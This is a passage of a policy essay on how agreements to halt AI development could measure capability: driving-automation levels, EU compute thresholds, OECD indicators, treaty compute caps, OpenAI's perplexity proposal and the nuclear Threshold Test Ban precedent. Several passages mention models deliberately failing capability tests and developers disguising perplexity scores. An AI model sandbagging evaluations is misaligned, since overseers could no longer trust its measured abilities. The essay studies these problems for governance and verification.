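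An AI developer under a halt criterion would likewise want investors and customers to think that its model had very general abilities, and inspectors to think that it did not. Tesla could defend both of its descriptions because the name described an ambition and the level described the driver's duties.

Other regulators require evidence from the vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. It translates Level 3 into behaviour that testers can observe. For example, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. The first version limited such systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

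A national authority approves each design, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. If one of them finds that a car does not comply, it notifies the authority that approved it. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in 2021. Just over a year later, Nevada admitted a version of the system on the basis of the company's own certification. Neither the United States nor China takes part in the UN arrangement on mutual recognition.

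China adopted a national standard in 2021 with six levels that closely follow SAE's, so rival states can agree on a scale when the grades determine only who is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the levels. Under the Act, a minister authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Authorised vehicles are expected to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This test addresses the public's main concern more directly than a level does, but it leaves more to official judgement.

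### Why the EU measures generality by computing power

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the providers of "general-purpose" AI models. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify the tasks or a passing score. Its preamble suggests that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data.

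In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose AI model. It concluded that such models have too many abilities and uses for anyone to list precisely what they must be able to do, so it chose an indicator instead. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

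The Commission preferred computing power because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after 1.7 trillion.

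A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, but it measures an input to training rather than the model's abilities. The Commission therefore treats it as an indicator that other evidence can outweigh. In one of its examples, a model that exceeds the limit does not count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The Commission had proposed a limit ten times lower, 10²², in a consultation a few months earlier, so the choice of number depended a good deal on judgement.

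The Act has a higher threshold for models that may pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

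The provider makes the first calculation. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations might really have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the threshold. This relative error is larger than that of most test scores in earlier sections. It may cause fewer disputes, though, because each generation of models often uses several times as much computing power as the last and few models land close to the threshold.

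A provider whose model exceeds the Act's training threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, and ability to learn new tasks. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission may order the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Providers' duties do not include halting training.

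Judging generality by test results would fit the wording of the Act better than counting operations. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked with outside researchers on ways to do this by measuring performance in separate cognitive domains. But the Commission would have to choose the domains, the tests and the pass mark, and companies would have reason to contest each choice. It also could not classify a model until the model could take the tests. A mixed rule might keep most of the benefit of both methods by using computing power to select models for testing and the test results to classify them.

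Computing power becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. A company can also train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of its ability at a lower cost. This is why the Commission has the power to amend the 10²⁵ threshold. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on who could amend theirs.

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

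In June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which resemble the AGI frameworks more closely than anything in the law does. It developed them over five years with more than 50 experts in fields such as computer science and psychology. The indicators consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Level 5 corresponds to full human ability, so the scales don't cover superintelligence. The first ratings describe the leading systems of late 2024.

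| Scale | Rating |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

A group of experts wrote the descriptions for each scale and looked for benchmarks, competitions and other research that showed which level AI had reached. Where they found no suitable test, they relied on their own judgement. The OECD called the scales a beta version, invited comments and planned regular updates. It intended them to help governments think about education and work, and a higher rating does not oblige anyone to act.

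The OECD had already seen experts disagree about such ratings. In 2021 it asked 11 computer scientists which questions in its test of adult skills AI could answer. They broadly agreed about reading but split over numeracy, partly because some imagined a separate program for each kind of question while others imagined one system that had to answer them all. Clearer instructions could have prevented that part of the disagreement, which is encouraging for a treaty office, but the OECD discovered the ambiguity only after the experts had answered.

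The indicators also rate the state of the art rather than each company's models. From a rating of 4 for problem solving, governments would learn that somebody had built such a system, but not which country had to stop. If a treaty used the scales, evaluators would have to apply them to one model at a time, and the parties would need a rule for combining the nine ratings. They might leave out the two scales for physical skills, since a model can attack a computer network without those skills.

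Another obstacle is political control. China, unlike the United States, does not belong to the OECD, so it would be accepting a scale from an organisation in which it has no vote. The two governments could still borrow the level descriptions and appoint their own experts in equal numbers. Their panel would need a rule for breaking ties, because each of the five levels is broad and a tie over whether a system had moved up one level could leave years of progress in dispute.

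### Which of the five demands each case met

The table applies the five demands on a trigger between rivals to each case, with driving automation divided by who does the grading.

| Case | Specified in advance | Same answer from separate evaluators | Before the danger | Hard to game | Other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 | Not publicly | Untested | No | No | Partly, through the panel |
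| Driving level chosen by the manufacturer | Yes | No | Yes, where a permit comes first | No | Barely |
| Driving system approved under UN rules | Yes | Largely | Yes, before sale | Partly | Yes, among participating countries |
| EU computing thresholds | Yes | Largely | Yes, before or during training | Partly | Yes, by the Commission |
| OECD indicators | Partly | Untested | No | Untested | Partly, from published evidence |

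The UN regulation and the EU thresholds are the most successful of these examples, and neither measures general ability. The regulation tests how a car behaves in a narrow set of conditions, and the thresholds are based on a count of calculations. The two attempts to grade general ability produced no binding verdict on any system. Two cases are too few to prove that such a grade could never work, but negotiators who proposed one would have no successful precedent to cite.

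Each of the binding cases also relied on an authority that could act against an uncooperative company. California could take Uber's cars off its roads, and the Commission can bar a model from the European market. Microsoft and OpenAI could have gone to court. Rival states usually have no such authority.

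## What proposed halt agreements measure

The best-known plans for halting AI development base their main limit on computing power. Some also ban AGI or superintelligence but include no test to show when a developer has built it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based instead on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

### A compute cap beside a ban on AGI

The second of 14 draft articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains two prohibitions. The first bans any system above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially set at 10²⁴ training operations. Systems between that limit and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ stay legal if their developers follow safety rules, such as getting outside audits and predicting dangerous capabilities. The second bans human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing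 power went into them.

The draft provides a test only for the compute cap. Miotti defines AGI as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but names no tasks, comparison group or pass mark. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10²³ operations and a rival state claims the model is human-level. The model is within the compute cap, so the dispute is about whether it violates the AGI ban. The draft's only procedure for settling that dispute is negotiation or another peaceful means that both states accept.

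Even a count of operations needs careful drafting. Miotti counts "single-precision" operations, which use 32-bit numbers. Developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading of the cap would leave out most of their computation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total of operations, whichever is higher.

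Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" for capability and expects developers to need less computing power over time, partly because of better prompting. The parties would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. Individual states could add national rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities, but the treaty would not depend on them.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

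*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) separates AI development that governments must prohibit from development they must manage. The prohibition would mainly cover a runaway to superintelligence, and it needs a precise definition and practical verification. Powerful general systems already exist and involve many grey areas, so Aguirre would leave them to strong institutions that can exercise judgement.

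He sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long, complex tasks without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, for instance, is strong only in intelligence. He considers a system an AGI if it is strong in all three.

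| Tier | Which systems | Condition for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited |

Evaluators have to judge whether a system belongs in the first four tiers, and a mistake leads to too much or too little paperwork. The ban in the top tier depends on computing power, which Aguirre says inspectors can count and audit "with relatively little ambiguity" once they have good rules. He also argues that AI chips are scarce and hard to make, and that manufacturers could add security features that reveal a chip's location or limit how much training it does.

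His training cap is 1,000 times higher than Miotti's, so it would permit far more capable models. The second limit, on operations per second, restricts how fast a finished system can run. It is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their theoretical top speed. A cap on training alone would not stop a developer from making a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it runs.

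### Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

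The proposals favour computing power as a measure in large part because inspectors can verify it. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. At half its top speed, an H100 chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 1,000 of them would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Sixteen, the largest group that the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would leave unmonitored, would need about four years.

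The cap is also low because, as Scher and colleagues write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. Their limit would bar new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), though people could keep using existing models. Inspectors can also stop an oversized run before it starts, whereas to enforce a capability limit they would need a trained model to test.

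The cap has the same weakness as the EU's thresholds, since it permits more capable models as training methods improve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match an earlier run of 8 × 10²⁴, and the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.25 × 10²³ to hold ability steady. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

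One proposed agreement allows changes to its thresholds during negotiations or after it takes effect. An executive council would govern the agreement, and it would be kept small, initially just the United States and China, so that it could respond quickly. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a treaty under which the head of the treaty's agency could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. A fast procedure is useful when training methods improve suddenly, but a training run that was legal when a state started it could become illegal a week later.

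The same draft would let the agency pause an approved run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This capability trigger has no scale, cutoff or test. Negotiators could add a danger test or an AGI score, and the compute cap would still apply even if they never agreed on one.

### Bans that define AI by its outcome

*If Anyone Builds It* defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligent AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar similarly described the target of their bill as "AI too powerful for humans to control".

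The legal objection to such definitions is that a ban has to work before the harm occurs. A court could not enforce a rule if the only proof of a violation were that the system had destroyed humanity. Other laws penalise the conditions that make harm likely. European regulators can fine a company for weak data security even if nobody has stolen anything, and American exporters commit an offence by supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the buyer does with it. On this argument, an AI ban should be defined by measurable precursors of harm, much as nuclear agreements specify quantities of material. Possible precursors include a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, acquire resources or deceive people systematically.

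Vague terms are riskier in a halt agreement than in criminal law. Courts apply them all the time, and judges manage to distinguish murder from manslaughter without a formula, but society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial. A company with good lawyers can also work right up to the edge of a vague rule, as many do with tax law. The problem is worse between rival states, which usually share no court.

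Treaty drafters have a better reply: they use the outcome only to state the treaty's purpose. *If Anyone Builds It* adds a presumption that anyone who trains a model without authorisation and above the operation limits is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would have to prove only the number of operations. This meets the demand for a measurable precursor, but critics of outcome-based bans also worry about compute caps. Officials may choose caps because they are easy to measure, and companies will look for ways around them. A model's ability to copy itself is closer to the actual danger than a count of operations, but testing for it requires a finished model, which a developer could train to fail the test.

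### OpenAI's successive thresholds

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles for an industry standard on superintelligence. OpenAI published their post a few hours after Anthropic's competing plan. The first principle is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

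Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds with perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable. In the post, Altman and Brockman give no number for any threshold and accept that applying the standards will take some judgement. They also do not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes.

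The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a model that can guess what comes next needs less information to reconstruct a text. New abilities have appeared as prediction improved, and Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits before more appear.

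The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that OpenAI associates with particular abilities. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. The perplexities in the third column assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
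| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing questions |
| The next expected stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes him asking developers not to cross common limits until they reach a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a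 successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

As a halt criterion, the plan specifies what to measure and what the result would trigger, but not the cutoff or who would decide whether it had been reached. The condition for resuming development is also unsettled, because two laboratories could disagree about whether a new monitoring method was good enough.

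### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N for a text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and perplexity is e raised to that power, the definition that Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, give in words.

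Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a text. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, and its natural logarithm is −4.61. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.15, which corresponds to a perplexity of 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model might assign the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of 1.9.

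Two evaluators can repeat this calculation much more easily than an AGI score. The model doesn't write an answer, so the calculation involves no grading or random word choice. It also requires no retries or human sample. With the same model, text and software settings, the results should differ only by tiny rounding errors.

The measurement can also be very precise. If the values of −ln p for single tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens were independent, a text of a million tokens would give a standard error of 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002. That is much smaller than the 0.06 gap between the model that answered open mathematics problems and the upper end of the next expected range. Real tokens are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but adding text would reduce it.

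### What weakens it

A model's perplexity depends on the text it is tested on. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on many kinds of language because a model's score on one kind does not necessarily carry over to others. OpenAI's published figures come from text in its internal codebase that it kept out of training. A company can use such figures to follow its own progress, but InfoCom points out that outsiders cannot verify them. A Chinese model trained on differently written code might score worse on OpenAI's text even if it were equally capable.

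A treaty office could commission new text in several languages after the models finished training, so that no model could have memorised it. But each new text would be slightly easier or harder than the last, so the office would need to run an old reference model on every text to put the scores on the same scale.

Tokenisation, the way a model divides text into tokens, also changes the score. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 0.01 to the same sentence, but one divides it into four tokens and the other into five. Their predictions are equally good, yet their log-perplexities are 1.15 and 0.92. Evaluators can avoid this by dividing the negative log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the sentence has 20 characters, both models score 0.23 per character. Taylor and McCoy propose a benchmark that adjusts for tokenisation so that evaluators can compare models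 from different developers.

A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect much of what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions can make it worse at predicting ordinary text even as it becomes more useful, so evaluators need the version from before fine-tuning. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that period, GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's AGI score. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level could therefore have missed nearly three years of progress.

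Evaluators also need the model's probabilities. Companies usually sell access to the finished model and may not reveal the probabilities of the version before fine-tuning. A developer that supplied these probabilities itself could easily make the model look weaker. For example, it could mix every prediction with 10% random guessing, then remove the guessing after the test. This would multiply most of the probabilities by about 0.9 and raise a log-perplexity of 0.68 to nearly 0.79. To prevent this, evaluators would have to run the model from its weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

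The link between perplexity and ability is also uncertain. No text is perfectly predictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the remaining gap if the floor were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were 0.20. Mint reports that Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. Equal drops in the score could therefore become more dangerous as models improve.

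The scale also has no point that marks human ability, although OpenAI's first principle is about limits relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that comparison, models passed human level years before anyone seriously claimed they were AGI.

### Reactions from researchers and rival companies

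Researchers outside OpenAI mostly welcomed the published data but were less sure about the limits. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Speaking personally, a colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus doubted that it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike a compute cap, perplexity reflects those gains when they improve pretraining.

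Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a cutoff, and Pachocki concedes the point. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small.

Rival companies have not adopted OpenAI's proposed perplexity score. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests, but thezvi complained that it had not named a specific one.

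Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their plan. It proposes principles for legislation rather than a halt, and Common Dreams quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He would let authorities block the training or release of a model that reached a certain capability level without matching safeguards. The summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives no scale for that level. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The waiting period is easy to check, but someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable".

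### Compute, perplexity and AGI scales compared

The table applies the five demands on a trigger between rivals to each measure.

| Demand | Training compute | Perplexity | AGI scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified in advance | Yes, in the draft treaties | Formula yes, text and cutoff no | Partly: the AGI score has a definite 100% mark, but the Levels of AGI have no agreed pass mark |
| Same answer from separate evaluators | Largely, with the same records and counting rules | Yes for the same model and text, less so across developers | Unlikely near a cutoff |
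| Met before the danger | Yes, if the cap is low and keeps falling | Possibly, since evaluators can measure it during training | Doubtful, since evaluators usually need a finished model |
| Hard to game | Partly: a state can hide chips or improve its methods | Partly, and only if evaluators run the model themselves | No: a model can fail on purpose |
| Other side can check | Largely, by tracking chips | Only with access to the weights | Only with long access to the model and its harness |

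Of the three measures, computing power is the best for stopping development early and for checking compliance from outside, which matter most between states that distrust each other. It is the worst indicator of what a model can do.

Perplexity could help with this weakness even if it never became a trigger. At a yearly review like the one in Miotti's draft, evaluators could measure the best model trained with 10²⁴ operations. If its log-perplexity on a fixed text had dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 in a year, training methods or data had improved, and the parties could lower the cap until the best permitted model scored 0.90 again. This would give them evidence of how fast the field was moving when they revised the cap. The method works only for models that evaluators can examine, so a state could avoid a lower cap by keeping its best training method out of the monitored runs.

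## How states have enforced limits on a disputed measurement

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty is the closest precedent for halting AI development based on a disputed score, because each side had to estimate the other's yields from thousands of kilometres away. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed on how to measure the yield of an explosion.

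### Choosing the number

The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that negotiators left the limit blank in the draft for the two leaders to fill in at their Moscow summit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100, and Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that US officials thought they could easily monitor any of the three limits, and concludes that Washington most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with American weapons. Governments choosing an AGI cutoff would also be tempted to pick one that left their own projects alone.

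The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976. Until then, both sides could test larger weapons, and some American tests were two to seven times the limit. Each government then assumed that the other already had the data for its next generation of warheads. An AI treaty with a delayed start would give developers a similar reason to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

### From ground motion to kilotons

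Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first measure the P wave, usually the first wave to arrive, at many stations and convert it into a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the wave's largest amplitude, T is the duration of one cycle and C corrects for distance. They then find the yield Y from

m = a + b log Y + bias correction

American seismologists estimated a and b from past explosions of known yield, using US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The official values are secret, but if b is 0.8, doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only 0.24, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield.

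The bias correction accounts for differences in geology between test sites. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces stronger signals from Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about this kind of error since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

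If b is 0.8 and Soviet signals are 0.35 magnitude units stronger, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons without a correction (150 × 10^(0.35/0.8)).

The estimates also had random error, which officials described as a "factor of two". If the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave reduces this error. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

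F = e^(ln K/√Z)

If two methods with independent errors are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. With three such methods, the factor is about 1.5. Combining methods doesn't reduce a bias they share, just as repeating an AI test doesn't reduce a bias that affects every run.

### How Washington came to allege violations

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. The next year the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In the example above, half the correction would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like a test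 of about 250 kilotons.

The Reagan administration turned these estimates into formal accusations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Of more than 200 Soviet explosions since the signing, about 10 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates were within the scatter expected if both countries had complied.

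Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. That was possible but unlikely, since a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less. A state that cheated also couldn't control the errors in the estimates. If it tested at 300 kilotons, about half the estimates would be above 300, a result that a legal test would produce only 1 time in 40. After four such tests, the chance of at least one estimate above 300 would be about 94%.

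The Pentagon also argued on military grounds that Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, so even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons could now help to develop a new one. A government that feared one illegal test would want more accurate measurements than one that feared a long series. The Office of Technology Assessment made the related point that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without judging how much risk is acceptable.

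van der Vink and Paine argue that the accuracy dispute was mainly a way to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan to help make the case for such a ban. But an official who had recently left the Pentagon also wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed long discussions of monitoring for exactly this reason. The agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a test ban were opposed to further limits on testing. AI evaluators who answer to a ministry with its own AI programme would have a similar conflict of interest.

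### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

Under the 1974 protocol, each side was to give the other the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area once both had ratified the treaty. Those figures would have helped correct the bias. But the Senate twice failed to approve ratification, partly because senators doubted the accuracy of the estimates. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

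Ronald Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. The administration expected the result to be accurate within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be about as accurate if the parties calibrated the Soviet site. With CORRTEX, misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

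In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140, the planned yield. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and neither government made an issue of the reading. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the Soviet test of 14 September at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site results.

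According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments agreed on a new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The protocol let each side use CORRTEX-style measurement, seismic measurement, or both on any test the other planned above 50 kilotons. If the bomb or its hole had an unusual layout, the measuring side could demand a reference test with a standard layout for comparison. Even if a country planned no tests above 50 kilotons, the other could measure two of its largest each year for the first five years, which would build confidence and improve the measuring side's remote estimates.

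The protocol set out how to measure a test but gave no third party the power to rule on violations. Either side could take a suspected violation to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which could act only if both agreed. American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union carried out its last one on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a method of measurement, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a high reading.

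### What made the estimate acceptable

| Feature | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | AGI scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shared physical model | Both sides accepted the physics of seismic and shock waves | No accepted theory connects a score to a quantity that exists apart from the test |
| Calibration on known cases | Explosions whose yields scientists had measured by other means | Evaluators can compare results on the same reference model, but nobody knows its "true" general intelligence |
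| On-site measurement | Cables beside the bomb and seismic stations inside the country | Possible, but it requires access to the model's weights or to computers running it |
| Agreed margin | One or two slight, unintended breaches a year did not count as violations | None yet, though negotiators could add one |

When the US government sent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1976, it included a statement of understanding that allowed a margin for error. Engineers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly, so a test planned for just under 150 kilotons might slightly exceed the limit. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily copy this margin, but they could not check a disputed score against a physical quantity such as yield. In Alaska, a test's announced yield of 80 kilotons exposed the error in the formula used to estimate yields in Nevada. When GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with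 one harness and 99.9% with another, nobody had a third measurement that could show which score was right.

Unlike a bomb, a model can also fail a test on purpose. A government could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but it had to dig the cavity first, and the protocol restricted tests in cavities larger than 20,000 cubic metres. A model's deliberate failure leaves no comparable physical evidence.

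### Significant quantities of nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards avoid some of these problems by measuring a precursor, the material for a bomb, so inspectors don't have to judge whether a state knows how to build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors time their visits to detect a loss of this size soon enough for governments to respond, which means within about a month for separated plutonium.

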